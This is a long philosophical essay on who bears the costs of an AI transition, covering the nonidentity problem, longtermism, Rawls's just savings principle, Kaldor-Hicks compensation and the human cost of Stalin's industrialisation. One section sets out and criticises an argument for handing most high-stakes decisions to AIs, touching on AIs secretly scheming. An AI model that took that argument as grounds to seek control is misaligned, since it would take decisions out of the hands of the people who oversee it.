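Parfit also identified a problem with the claim that a bad transition would harm later generations. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, a community uses up its natural resources, so people live slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. But the policy also changes who meets whom and when they conceive children, and a child conceived even a month later would come from a different egg and sperm. The people who live badly after two centuries would never have existed if the community had conserved its resources. As long as their lives are worth living, the policy has not made them worse off.

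The pace of an AI transition would affect which people are later born. Whether a country automates its offices in five years or in fifteen affects where people live, whether they have work and when they start families. A woman born in 2150 after a rushed transition might wish her society were freer or more equal. But she usually can't say that a slower transition would have been better for her, because then her parents would probably never have been born.

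The problem also weakens the case for sacrifice. A government can't truthfully tell the people it impoverishes that their hardship will rescue later generations from a worse life, because different people would have lived on the gentler path. It has to argue that a world with better-off people is better, even though no later person is better off than they would otherwise have been.

Many philosophers conclude from this that outcomes can be worse without being worse for anyone, and so adopt an impersonal view at least in part. A few, such as David Boonin, accept that the community in Parfit's case does nothing wrong. Others hold that an act can wrong people without leaving them worse off. In an example from Gregory Kavka, a couple takes $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child has a life worth living and would not otherwise exist, yet the couple's conduct is outrageous.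 On this account, people born under an AI-backed dictatorship could say that its founders wronged them, even though they owe their existence to the dictatorship.

None of this weakens the complaint of someone whom the transition ruins in 2030. That person already existed when the decision was made, and would have had a better life on another path. Since an AI transition might take only twenty years, this is true of most of the people who would bear its costs. Even if their descendants are happy and grateful, that does not settle the matter, because the descendants are not the people who were wronged. Endpoint-only evaluation gives the complaint no weight, and only process-sensitive evaluation can count the wrong as well as the loss. It is harder to say whether the descendants have a claim of their own, since they would not have been born without the wrong.

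Someone could try to avoid all these puzzles by being neutral about creating people. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Greaves reports John Broome's argument against one version of this view, which holds that a world with an extra person is exactly as good as the world without them. On that version, a world where the person has a wellbeing of 5 and a world where the same person has a wellbeing of 100 are each as good as the world without them. The two worlds must then be as good as each other, which is absurd.

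Counting only people who exist now leads to a worse result. Suppose one AI system would give everyone born after 2200 a blissful life, and another would give the same number of different people a life of torment. A strict version of the view ranks the two systems equally. Some philosophers instead measure how far each person falls short of the best life that person could have had, but the simplest form of this approach also ranks two futures equally when no one lives in both. Most people who find the narrow view attractive will therefore want to combine it with some impersonal concern for the future. Jeff McMahan and Parfit both explored such combinations, though nobody has worked out in enough detail how to balance the two concerns.

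### Would it matter if AIs replaced us?

Suppose that AIs take over and flourish for a billion years, and that humans die out. In a peaceful version, people live long and comfortable lives and gradually stop having children. In a violent version, the AIs kill everyone in a week. An endpoint-only evaluator must rank the two equally. A total utilitarian must rank them almost equally, because the loss from the shortened lives is negligible beside the welfare of the AIs. Both evaluators also need to know whether the AIs feel anything. A classical utilitarian would place no value on a civilisation in which nobody is conscious, however brilliant it was, because it would contain no happiness.

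Definitions of "existential catastrophe" differ on this point. Both versions qualify under the definition that includes human extinction. Bostrom's 2003 definition refers to the destruction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or the loss of its potential. Flourishing AIs that began on Earth might count as such life, so a version that includes them might not qualify.

Some writers welcome at least part of this prospect. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, with humans surviving but no longer in charge. On this view, AIs could be far more virtuous than people, because their makers can aim for virtue and evolution did not. They could also be cleverer, and fast enough to manage a period of very rapid change. The post adds that past societies committed great wrongs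 without noticing, and that ours may do the same to digital minds, which could come to vastly outnumber humans. Bentham's Bulldog estimates that handing over power would benefit at least billions of digital minds for every human who lost political influence.

Under the proposal, there should be strong evidence before any handover that the AIs are not secretly scheming. The AIs should also have shown skill at philosophy, stable preferences, a willingness to revise their values and good judgement on smaller decisions. Humans might keep the solar system and let AIs decide what happens in the rest of space. One way to reach the same result would be to give digital minds the vote and wait for them to become the majority.

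On a person-affecting view, creating billions of beings who don't yet exist does not benefit them, so their happiness cannot make up for what living people lose. Bentham's Bulldog replies that even many person-affecting views favour multiplying happy people if these are psychologically continuous with someone already alive. The person-affecting objection also stops applying to digital minds once they exist, because they are then particular individuals whom people can harm. A view that excluded them only because they run on computers would need some other justification.

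The narrow person-affecting view also does little to protect humanity as such. It gives grounds for condemning the violent takeover, but few for objecting to the peaceful one, in which everyone alive does well and later generations of humans are never born. Objecting to the peaceful takeover requires a human-centred view, on which the continuation of human life, culture or self-government matters in its own right. For example, a parent who wants grandchildren usually wants more than for something to be happy in 2200.

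Some human-centred critics worry that the AIs' values would be alien. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human values will also drift beyond recognition over long periods unless somebody locks them in, which would be worse. Other critics worry that people would lose their say. Bentham's Bulldog replies that democratic participation is perhaps valuable only because it produces good decisions, and that we already hand decisions to elected representatives. But voters can remove a representative, which weakens the comparison. Bentham's Bulldog does suggest a legal process for taking power back if the handover comes early, but it would need to work against rulers much more capable than the people invoking it.

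Evidence is also a problem. People could check the AIs' philosophy fairly well where they already know what good reasoning looks like, but the handover is meant to produce moral conclusions that people would resist, and on those questions they would mostly be trusting the AIs' own account. Bentham's Bulldog remarks that within 500 years we will either know whether we have solved alignment, the problem of giving AIs the goals we intend, or be dead. For anyone who cares about the people alive in those 500 years, that is a reason for humans to keep control until we know, since they can still hand it over later.

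### The value of variety

Many people would find a future full of identical AIs disappointing, however happy the AIs were. The philosopher William MacAskill has built a theory around that reaction. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft based on work with Christian Tarsney, observes that almost every standard theory recommends a monoculture. Under these theories, if one kind of mind produces the most welfare per unit of energy, the best use of the universe is to copy that mind as often as physics allows.

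MacAskill imagines all possible kinds of experience as a landscape that starts out dark. Each good experience lights up its own spot and the area around it. Further experiences of the same kind add less and less light, and each spot has a maximum brightness. The value of a world is the total light from good experiences minus a similar total for bad ones.

In a simplified version, the landscape is a grid of nine cells, and a cell that has received x units of welfare has a brightness of x/(x + 1). The first unit raises the brightness from 0 to 0.5, and the next two raise it only to 0.75. Copies of a single experience can light at most six cells in MacAskill's example, so their value never reaches 6 however many there are. A varied population can approach 9. The theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by assuming that barely good experiences can light only a small part of the landscape. MacAskill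 defends that assumption partly by saying that it gives the right result, which will not persuade anyone who doubts the result.

This view gives a reason to keep humans around that doesn't depend on who already exists. If AIs have very different experiences from ours, a world with both is richer than a world of AIs alone. But this may not be a reason to keep many humans, or to let them govern. It also gives little protection to the generation that lives through a transition. MacAskill expects a near-perfect world to need trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, and wants the theory to behave much like the total view until a population contains vast numbers of near-duplicates, so ten billion people would still be a tiny part of the sum.

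The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whom *The Reified Referent* quotes, objects that "no one benefits from this variety". MacAskill replies that the claim was never that each person in the varied world is better off. He sees the main problem as the fact that suffering saturates too. If a world already contains enough torment of a certain kind, one barely good life can outweigh any additional amount of it. Such cases would require astronomical numbers of near-copies, but digital minds would make those numbers possible.

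### Should the long run dominate?

The best case for letting the long run dominate doesn't depend on the total view or on settling other galaxies, as Bostrom imagines. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. Thornley's *Summary* of the paper gives their estimates of how many people are still to come: at least 10¹⁴ in expectation, and 10²⁴ if one allows for space settlement or digital minds. Even if we can't change that number, we might change how well those people live, for example by preventing a lock-in of cruel institutions. As Southan (2022) explains, the argument then doesn't depend on whether adding happy people is good. It needs only three premises: people matter equally whenever they live, very many will live later, and we can predictably affect how they fare. Anyone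 who would accept a permanently worse world to spare the present generation some hardship has to reject one of these premises.

A narrow person-affecting view rejects the argument even in this form, because different people would exist under the better institutions than under the worse ones. But anyone who rejects it for this reason must also be indifferent between future bliss and future torment, which seems hard to accept.

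One reply that takes future people more seriously is to limit aggregation, the adding up of many people's interests. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, the philosopher Emma Curran (2025) asks us to imagine an unconscious man lying on a railway track. A bystander can save him by stopping the train, but this will make all the passengers late. Surely she must stop it, however many passengers there are. If so, even a vast number of small complaints cannot together outweigh one person's complaint against dying.

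Curran then describes a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. A hundred million people face a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe, and the research would halve that risk. In expectation, it would save fifty lives. But it would reduce each person's risk by only one in two million, while the treatment would almost certainly save each patient's life. If Arthur must compare claims person by person, the patients' claims are stronger.

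We can also consider the chance that someone will die, without asking who. This doesn't strengthen the case for the research, because the catastrophe would kill everyone or no one, and Arthur changes the chance of any deaths by only one in two million. It would if the hundred million people faced separate risks, because about a hundred of them would then almost certainly die, and the research would save about half of those. Milder views allow some adding up of claims, so that saving ten people from quadriplegia can outweigh saving one from death, but they still exclude claims that are very weak compared with the competing one. Curran concludes that most efforts to help the far future generate only such weak claims, because we are so bad at influencing events a thousand years away. *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views* (Heikkinen, 2022) likewise disputes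 Greaves and MacAskill's claim that their view suits plausible non-consequentialist theories.

Anyone who accepts these limits has strong grounds to oppose a transition that ruins living people to improve each later person's prospects by a tiny amount. But they must also accept letting fifty people die, in expectation, where they could have let ten die. The limits also protect less against haste than they may seem to, because an AI catastrophe might kill people who are alive today. If each of them faces a 5% risk of death, each has a substantial claim to have that risk reduced, even without adding their claims together.

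Many people also distrust any argument in which a tiny probability of vast value outweighs everything else. On the total view, a gamble with a 99.99999% chance of appalling suffering is better than a guarantee of a billion galaxies of bliss, provided the outcome in the remaining cases is good enough. MacAskill calls this fanaticism and shows how easily one can be led into it. A 99.9% chance of ten times as much welfare seems better than a guarantee of the original amount. If it is, one should seemingly accept the same trade repeatedly. After 50,000 trades, the chance of getting any welfare at all is about two in 10²².

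A theory that sets a maximum possible value, such as the saturation view, stops this sequence. If a guaranteed outcome has 60% of the maximum value, a gamble between something better and nothing can beat it only if the chance of success is above 60%. Other philosophers propose ignoring sufficiently small probabilities, which requires giving up some standard principles of rational choice.

Distrust of tiny probabilities is a good reply to the claim that a one-in-thirty-billion-billion change in humanity's prospects could justify sacrificing everyone alive. It is a much weaker reply when the probabilities are ordinary. If a government could lower the risk of human extinction from 5% to 4%, it would save, in expectation, a hundred million of the ten billion people now living, even without counting future people.

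## May some people be made to pay for what others will gain?

Even when a sacrifice would very probably make the future better, the people who make it often don't benefit. The philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), thought this was true of history as a whole. Earlier generations seemed to toil over the foundations of a building that only the last would have the good fortune to live in. Kant found this strange but unavoidable, because individuals die while the species carries on, so human reason can develop fully only over many lifetimes.

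Kant's builders worked on the building without meaning to, while pursuing their own ends. The Russian writer Alexander Herzen was concerned instead with leaders who demand the sacrifice. In *From the Other Shore*, written around the failed revolutions of 1848, a speaker asks whether we want to condemn everyone now alive to be "caryatids supporting a floor for others some day to dance on". (Caryatids are carved women who serve as columns in Greek buildings.) People alive now would certainly suffer for a benefit that may never come, and if every generation must serve the next, no generation will ever enjoy it.

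Parts of the book are dialogue, and other passages tend toward the opposite view, so the speech may not express Herzen's settled opinion. Still, *Alexander Herzen's radical liberalism* (2022) finds the same distrust of ideal futures in his politics. Herzen wanted ordinary people to be free during their society's transition as well as after it.

In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) considers such feelings about the generations natural but misplaced. Economic benefits pass only forwards in time. Nobody can change that, so it is neither just nor unjust, but the way institutions deal with it can be. On this account, Kant's builders were unlucky, but nobody wronged them. People who plan an AI transition, however, can choose how much of the burden falls on those now alive.

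### How much does one generation owe the next?

Rawls looks for fair principles by imagining people who must agree on them behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or place in society. When these people decide how much each generation should save for later ones, they also don't know which generation they belong to. Saving here includes passing on knowledge and culture as well as machines and factories.

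The people choosing in this set-up might as well save nothing, because they know that they are all contemporaries and that nothing they agree on can change whether earlier generations saved. *The Savings Problem in the Original Position* (Brandstedt 2016) compares this problem to a prisoner's dilemma. To avoid it, Rawls at first assumed that the people choosing care about their descendants. According to *The role of previous generations in the just savings principle* (Pontin 2019), criticism from Thomas Nagel, Parfit and Jane English led him to require instead that they choose a principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. They then can't choose a rule of leaving nothing if they would want to inherit something.

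The resulting just savings principle sets a different rate for each level of wealth. Rawls gives no figures, but the principle might require a society of subsistence farmers to save 3% of its income and an industrial one to save 15%. Poor generations owe less because saving hurts them more. Nobody behind the veil could accept a very high rate for early generations in good faith, knowing that their own society might be the poor one.

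The required saving also ends once it has served its purpose of establishing just institutions and securing everyone's basic liberties, which Rawls thinks a society can do without great wealth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that people then need only maintain those institutions and leave their successors at least as much as they received. A prosperous and just democracy therefore could not demand hardship from its citizens merely to make the people of 2100 ten times richer, but it could demand a good deal to stop AI from destroying its institutions, because preserving them is a duty at every stage.

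Picchio (2024) disputes the view that the duty to accumulate ends. *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* argues that Rawls gave the people behind the veil too few principles to choose from, and that with more options they would pick one requiring continual growth. If Picchio is right, it would be harder to use Rawls against those who want AI mainly for the wealth it will bring, though poor generations might still owe less than rich ones.

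The utilitarian theory of saving can be far more demanding. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much a nation should save to get as close as possible, over all time, to the highest level of enjoyment it could reach. Ramsey called that level Bliss, or B. If a nation consumes x a year, which gives it enjoyment U(x), and one more pound of consumption would add u(x), the right amount to save, s, satisfies

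s × u(x) = B − U(x)

Ramsey illustrates the rule with a family that has £500 a year. Bliss is worth 8 units of enjoyment a year, and spending £200 gives the family 3, which is 5 short of bliss. At that level of spending, an extra pound adds about 1/60 of a unit. Multiplying the £300 left over by 1/60 gives 5, which equals the shortfall, so under the rule the family should save £300 and live on £200, although spending the whole £500 would give it 5 units instead of 3.

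John Maynard Keynes suggested a simple explanation to Ramsey. If the family saves one pound less this year, it reaches every later stage of its progress 1/300 of a year late. It loses 1/300 of a year at Bliss and gains 1/300 of a year at its present level, a net loss of 5/300, or 1/60, of a unit. The extra pound of spending is worth exactly that much, so the family can't do better by saving slightly more or less.

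The sacrifice is so large because every pound saved brings the whole of the future forward, and the rule counts enjoyment equally whenever it occurs. Ramsey admitted that the resulting rate is "greatly in excess of that which anyone would normally suggest". The rate also depends on the strong assumptions that the community lasts for ever, that no war or earthquake wipes out its savings, and that later generations don't squander them.

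Ramsey also set aside inventions that would arrive however much people saved. He noted that these could strengthen the case for saving by creating new needs that savings would help to meet, or weaken it by making income much easier to earn. If superintelligence is going to make later people enormously rich anyway, taking money from poor people today to add to that wealth does little good, even on a utilitarian count, unless the sacrifice makes superintelligence arrive sooner or turn out better.

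Rawls objects that the utilitarian principle may demand heavy sacrifices from poorer generations for the sake of later ones that are far better off. He and Ramsey both reject giving later people less weight, and Ramsey calls discounting their enjoyment "ethically indefensible." A discount rate would reduce the sacrifice, but Rawls regards it as an ad hoc correction to a principle he thinks is mistaken because it sets one group's losses against another group's gains.

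Rawls does allow a generation's burden to exceed the fair share, but only when keeping to the limit would do more harm to the people who bear it. Keynes had defended the inequality of nineteenth-century capitalism because it made possible an immense build-up of capital. Rawls takes the defence to be that the workers who bore the burden would themselves have been even worse off under any other arrangement, which may or may not be true.

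### The patient and the generation

A harsh reform can hurt people who never benefit from it, though politicians sometimes describe such a reform as surgery, painful now but good for the country later. A surgical patient who endures six weeks of pain may get twenty more years of life and decide that the operation was worth it. But when a country goes through twenty years of hardship for its grandchildren, some of those who suffer die before anything improves, and the later gains don't leave them better off.

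Philosophers call this difference the separateness of persons. *Separateness of Persons*, a page on utilitarianism.net, traces the best-known version of the objection to Rawls. He charged that utilitarianism weighs a whole society's gains and losses the way one person sensibly weighs their own, as if everyone were a single person. Nozick wrote that someone used for another's benefit "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice".

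Utilitarians have several replies to this. In Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), J. J. C. Smart asks why, if it is rational to choose the pain of a dentist visit to prevent a toothache, it isn't rational to choose a similar pain for Jones when only that would spare Robinson pain equal to the toothache. *Sacrifice and Separate Persons* (2005) points out that nobody claims the sacrifice is for the victim's own good. It quotes R. M. Hare, who thought that equal concern for separate people required giving everyone's interests equal weight. Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, argues that the best form of utilitarianism escapes the objection because it can value each person's welfare separately. Such a utilitarian would regret Jones's loss for Jones's sake, even when Robinson's gain outweighs it.

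These replies deal well with the charge that utilitarians fail to notice that Jones and Robinson are different people. But they still permit someone to hurt Jones for Robinson's benefit, which is what Rawls and Nozick mainly object to. Smart's comparison also leaves out that the person at the dentist's has decided to go and will be the one without a toothache.

The objection can't rule out every sacrifice, because Rawls's own savings principle requires people to give up consumption for successors they will never meet. Rawls asks whether each person could accept a rule without knowing which position they would occupy. A modest tax for schools and research might pass this test. A plan that leaves a minority destitute to make everyone born later slightly richer would probably fail, because anyone judging the plan might be in that minority.

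An AI transition could be much shorter than the history Kant had in mind, so many of the people who endure its hardships may live to benefit. If hardship starts in 2030 and lasts twenty years, someone who is 30 at the start will be 50 when prosperity arrives, with perhaps thirty-five good years ahead. The comparison with surgery may suit that person quite well, apart from the missing consent, but it doesn't suit someone who is 70 in 2030. A government that defends hardship by saying "we" will all be better off should therefore say how many of the people who endure it will live to benefit, and what it will do for the others.

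### Being glad of the outcome

Towards the end of his life, Parfit imagined successors who create worlds that, "though failing to justify past suffering", would give everyone, including those who suffered most, reasons to be glad that the universe exists (*On What Matters*, 2017). An earlier volume (2011) is closer to a utilitarian calculation. In it, Parfit is inclined to believe that the past has been worth it "in Utilitarian hedonistic terms", because it has contained more happiness than suffering.

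Someone can be glad of an outcome without thinking that what led to it was justified. Suppose a woman loses her husband in a mine the owner knew was unsafe. Years later she remarries and has two children whom she loves. She is glad of her life, and she knows that these children would not exist if her first husband had lived. The owner still had no right to save money on pit props, and it would be outrageous for him to mention the children in his defence.

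It is less obvious that the people who suffered most would have reasons to be glad. Many of them died in misery, and a splendid civilisation a million years later does nothing for them. Parfit's remark makes sense if people can have reasons to welcome things that don't benefit them. Kant seems to have thought that they can learn to. VoegelinView's *Kant’s Teaching of Historical Progress and Its Cosmopolitan Goal* quotes his hope that children will "learn to rejoice at the world’s progress" even when it brings them or their country no advantage. But having a reason to welcome an outcome isn't the same as consenting to suffer for it. A volunteer who gives years to a cause and a prisoner forced to work for it may both be pleased when it succeeds, though only the volunteer agreed to the work.

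Gladness is also a poor guide to choosing a transition. The agreed, rushed and seized routes all lead to the same world in 2100, so people there would have equally good reasons to be glad of it whichever route had produced it. They would be glad even if most of the suffering along the way had served no purpose. A planner who says "they will thank us in the end" may be right, but would still have to show that the suffering was necessary and that the planner was entitled to impose it.

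### Could the winners repay the losers?

The Kaldor-Hicks test is meant to settle whether a change is worthwhile without comparing one person's happiness with another's. A stricter test would approve a change only if it made someone better off and nobody worse off, but almost every large reform hurts somebody. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor proposed a weaker test, and John Hicks took up the idea the same year. A change passes if the winners gain enough that they could fully repay the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually repay them. Kaldor's example was the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, tariffs on imported grain, which made food cheaper and reduced landlords' income. Kaldor thought an economist could show that compensation was possible, but that whether landlords should receive it was a political question.

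Suppose a town of a thousand people is considering whether to let a company build a data centre. The data centre would bring 900 residents benefits worth $10,000 each, but its noise and pollution would cost the other 100 residents $50,000 each. The benefits total $9 million and the costs total $5 million, so the town would have a net gain of $4 million. If each of the 900 residents who benefit paid about $5,556 into a fund, the town could fully compensate the other 100.

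| | Each of 900 winners | Each of 100 losers | Town as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data centre | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Built, nobody compensated | +$10,000 | −$50,000 | +$4 million |
| Built, losers repaid in full | +$4,444 | $0 | +$4 million |
| Built, losers paid $60,000 each | +$3,333 | +$10,000 | +$4 million |

The data centre passes the test whether or not the losers get anything. The difference between the second row and the third would be enormous to someone who lost $50,000, and it is a difference in path. The town builds the same data centre and gets the same total benefit in both cases. By 2100 all the original residents will be dead, and the town may look the same either way, unless the unpaid losses have left their grandchildren poorer. Someone who judges only the endpoint then has no reason to care whether the losers were paid. Someone who counts welfare along the whole path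 does have a reason, especially if the losers were poor and the money meant more to them. Someone who cares about process can add that the winners took something from their neighbours without paying for it.

Kaldor's test also has a technical weakness. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change can pass the test and then, once it has happened, reversing it can pass too. The more practical defence of not compensating losers is that if a government approves hundreds of projects that pass the test, a person who loses from one will probably gain from several others. This defence is reasonable for bypasses and tariff changes, but much less reassuring for an AI transition, which may happen only once and may leave some people without a livelihood for the rest of their working lives.

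A stricter proposal by the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell would make the payment part of the decision. As Rawls describes it, nobody may put a new public project to the vote without also proposing how to share the costs, and the whole package needs nearly unanimous approval. If the project is worth having, some division of the costs should win that approval. The procedure would be hard to run because residents might exaggerate their losses to get more money. Wicksell also saw that the procedure is fair only if the existing distribution of wealth and property rights is just, since otherwise those who have too much can block any change that would leave them worse off.

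Compensating the losers is harder still when the winners haven't been born, because people in 2060 can't send food or medicine back to 2030. But a government can borrow from people who are well off in 2030, pay the losers at once and leave the winners of 2060 to repay the loan. Actual compensation across generations is therefore often possible, if lenders are confident enough in the later gains.

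### Will superintelligence repair the damage?

Some prominent people in technology expect AI to repair harms that its own development makes worse. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in September 2024 that AI would bring triumphs such as "fixing the climate". This forecast does not by itself justify any harm. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, went further the next month and argued for going all in on data centres, because "we are never going to meet our climate goals anyway". He preferred to bet on AI solving the problem than to hold AI back. On this argument, extra emissions are justified now because they help to bring about a superintelligence that will clean them up later.

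*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft philosophy chapter that cites both men, calls the gamble unacceptable. One reason is that intelligence has many dimensions, so a system could far exceed us on some and still lack what a particular problem needs. Another is that climate change is partly a coordination problem, because many governments and companies would have to act against their short-term interests. A solution would also have to be morally acceptable, affordable and quick. The chapter adds that a system able to solve what humans can't would need enough autonomy to set its own goals, and those goals might be bad for us.

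Some of the chapter's doubts about what AI can do are out of date. The chapter says there is no good reason to assume that fluency in language can turn into scientific creativity, but a mathematician working with Claude has since proved the Riemann hypothesis. The point about coordination has held up better, since a computer can't make governments agree on who closes their coal plants first. AI could avoid part of that difficulty by making clean power so cheap that nobody needs persuading, though this would still take years of building.

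Even people who are optimistic about the technology can overestimate the benefit of building faster, by counting repairs that would probably have happened anyway. Suppose the extra emissions do 10 units of harm for certain, and a repair by superintelligence would prevent 100 units. If building faster raises the chance of a repair in time from 30% to 50%, it prevents 20 units in expectation and is worth the harm. If it raises the chance only from 45% to 50%, it prevents 5 units in expectation and isn't worth the harm. Multiplying 100 by 50% would wrongly credit the extra emissions with preventing 50 units in both cases. Ord's condition for a lasting gain, that it would never have come about otherwise, guards against a similar mistake.

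If the sums do favour building faster, the argument passes something like the Kaldor-Hicks test, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, not that they actually do. A farmer whose family dies in a flood in 2035 gets nothing from a stable climate in 2060. Repair stops further damage, but only some of those who have already suffered will live to benefit from it. Defenders of AI argue similarly that later abundance will make up for lost jobs.

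To come closer to Rawls's exception, Schmidt's argument would have to show that the people harmed by the extra emissions would suffer even more if companies built fewer data centres, perhaps because AI will soon give them better flood warnings or hardier crops. That might be true of some of them, and researchers could look for evidence. The claim that the world will miss its climate targets anyway isn't such evidence, because missing them by more does more harm.

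Companies that are confident harm will be repaired later could also promise to pay if it isn't. If a company thinks there is a 95% chance that AI will prevent $1 billion of future losses from its emissions, a promise to cover those losses has an expected cost of about $50 million by its own estimate. It could set money aside in advance so that payment to victims wouldn't depend on the company staying in business. If it refuses such terms, it is asking other people to bear the risk that the repair fails.

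The same complaint can apply to delay. Suppose a government holds back medical AI for ten years to lower a risk that falls mainly on people born after 2100. A patient who dies in the sixth year, for lack of a treatment the AI would have found, loses their life to make those people safer and gets nothing in return. The government would have a better answer if the delay also lowered the patient's own risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, or if the government spent heavily on other treatments in the meantime.

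## Who paid for earlier economic transformations, and who is paying for this one?

In an invented example, the writer can state what people sacrifice and what that achieves. Anyone judging a real transformation has to estimate what would have happened without it, and this estimate can matter more than whether they judge the path or only the end.

### Stalin's industrialisation

In 1928 the Soviet Union was still mostly a country of peasants. Over the next few years Stalin's government forced them into collective farms, took their grain at low prices, exported some of it to pay for machinery and moved millions of people into industry. In 1962 the economic historian Alec Nove asked whether Russia could have industrialised without these policies. Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues tried to answer his question with a model in *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* (2013).

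The model divides the economy into farming and everything else. Before the First World War, about 85% of working-age Russians worked in agriculture and produced half the country's output, so the average worker outside farming produced more than five times as much as a farm worker. In a well-functioning market, people would have changed jobs until the gap was small. Economists call whatever stops people from moving a wedge, and measure it as though it were a tax on changing jobs. Other wedges hold back investment or keep prices above costs. The Soviet Union had no such market, but the researchers could calculate which wedges and productivity levels would have led a market economy to produce and consume what the Soviet Union did.

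For comparison, they simulated an unreformed Tsarist Russia that kept its average wedges from 1885–1913 and its old productivity trends. They left the Second World War out of both histories and assumed that Soviet productivity would have grown at the Tsarist rate after 1940, which is generous to Stalin. They then calculated the percentage change in consumption that would make a household indifferent between the two histories.

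By this measure, households lost 24.1% of their consumption between 1928 and 1940 because of Stalin's policies. Within about five years, productivity fell by 19% in farming and by a third elsewhere, partly because the government had exiled or killed many of the most productive peasants and filled the factories with untrained villagers. After 1940, lower barriers to investment and to leaving farm work outweigh the weak productivity, and someone born in 1940 gains 16.5% over a lifetime. Someone born in 1928 lives through both periods and ends up 1.0% worse off.

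An endpoint-only evaluator would approve because of the 16.5% gain, while a whole-path evaluator would start from the 1.0% loss. That figure is so close to zero that whether it is a loss at all depends on how much the later years count. The model discounts the future at about 4% a year, so the thirteen years up to 1940 carry about 41% of the total weight. Without discounting, the later gains would eventually outweigh the early loss. The model also assumes that the person "born in 1928" lives for ever. A real person would have fewer good years, and someone who died in 1935 would have had none.

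None of the three figures would be much use to someone who also judges a transition by its path, because the calculation leaves out repression. Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich (2024), in *New Russian Economic History*, put deaths from political executions, labour camps and famines between 1922 and 1952 at about 11.7 million. About 7.9 million of these deaths came from the famine of 1932–33, for which historians' estimates range from 5 million to 10.8 million. The state also deported at least 5.8 million people. Deaths on this scale can even raise average consumption, because each survivor has more land. Cheremukhin and colleagues avoided giving Stalin credit for this by using the actual population in both histories, but this means the deaths don't count as a loss either.

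The verdict also depends on what Stalin's policies are compared with. War and revolution had left the country with much less capital in 1928 than it would have had if Tsarist trends had continued, and Stalin's later policies didn't cause that shortfall. If the simulated Tsarist economy starts with the same low capital, the 1.0% loss becomes a 5.3% gain. But a return to the Tsarist economy was not an option in 1928. The obvious alternative was to continue the New Economic Policy (NEP), under which peasants had farmed for themselves and sold their produce on markets since 1921. The table gives the effect of Stalin's policies on welfare, as a percentage of consumption, against several alternatives.

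| Alternative to Stalin's policies | 1928–40 | From 1928 onwards | From 1940 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsarist trends | −24.1 | −1.0 | +16.5 |
| Tsarist trends, with the capital of 1928 | −10.1 | +5.3 | +16.9 |
| NEP, industrial productivity growing 0.5% a year | −3.7 | +0.2 | +3.2 |
| NEP, industrial productivity growing 2% a year | −9.8 | −20.1 | −27.7 |
| Japanese trends, with the capital of 1928 | −23.4 | −22.7 | −22.2 |

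Someone who judges only the endpoint would look at the last column, which ranges from a gain of 17% to a loss of 28%. Cheremukhin and colleagues regard 0.5% growth under the NEP as a cautious assumption, while Japan grew at 2% between the wars. If the NEP could have matched Japan's rate, even someone who gave no weight to the victims of the 1930s would have to reject Stalin's policies.

The same four economists published a journal version in 2017, *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*. As Zhuravskaya and colleagues point out, it compares GDP per head instead of welfare, so the welfare figures rest on the working paper alone. Sergei Guriev is an author of all three works. The journal version now attributes Tsarist Russia's failure to industrialise mainly to monopolies and barriers to new firms, and finds no evidence that village institutions did much to keep workers on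 the land. If that is right, breaking up cartels would have achieved much of what Stalin achieved, without a famine.

The economic historian Robert Allen takes a much more favourable view of Soviet growth in *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*. He estimates that consumption per head rose by about a quarter between 1928 and the late 1930s, and that the daily food supply rose from about 2,500 calories a person to 2,900. He also doubts that Tsarist Russia would have kept growing, since world wheat prices collapsed between the wars and most other wheat exporters stagnated or declined. Other historians dispute his figures for food.

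Yet Allen doesn't think collectivisation was needed. In his simulations, planned investment in heavy industry and a policy of hiring workers even when they added less to output than their wage explain nearly all the growth. Adding collectivisation raises GDP in 1939 by only 5% and lowers consumption per head. Allen calls collectivisation and repression "human catastrophes that brought at most meagre economic returns". The more optimistic account of Soviet growth therefore doesn't justify the worst suffering.

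The people who suffered had not agreed to it. According to the researchers' summary for VoxEU, 1.4 million peasants took part in more than 6,500 riots in March 1930 alone, and the government crushed them all. The gains went largely to other people. Allen finds that real wages fell in most urban jobs, and that most of the extra consumption went to people who moved from the country to the city. Harrison (1997), in *Stalinism in Post-Communist Perspective*, adds that those who stayed where they were, as workers or farmers, became poorer, as did those the state deported or imprisoned. Millions of others rose in society, which helps explain why the system lasted. Harrison knew of no Western economic historian since 1968 who had argued that the economic results justified the deaths.

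### The Engels' pause

Nobody planned Britain's industrial revolution, but many workers waited decades for any benefit. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

Allen thinks the inequality was part of how the economy grew. New machines made capital more valuable, so profits rose, and factory owners reinvested them. Once there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, wages began to grow in line with output. This resembles Keynes's defence of nineteenth-century inequality, but Allen's model assumes that savings come from property income. It therefore can't be used to test whether a government could have taxed some of those profits to support displaced workers without slowing growth much.

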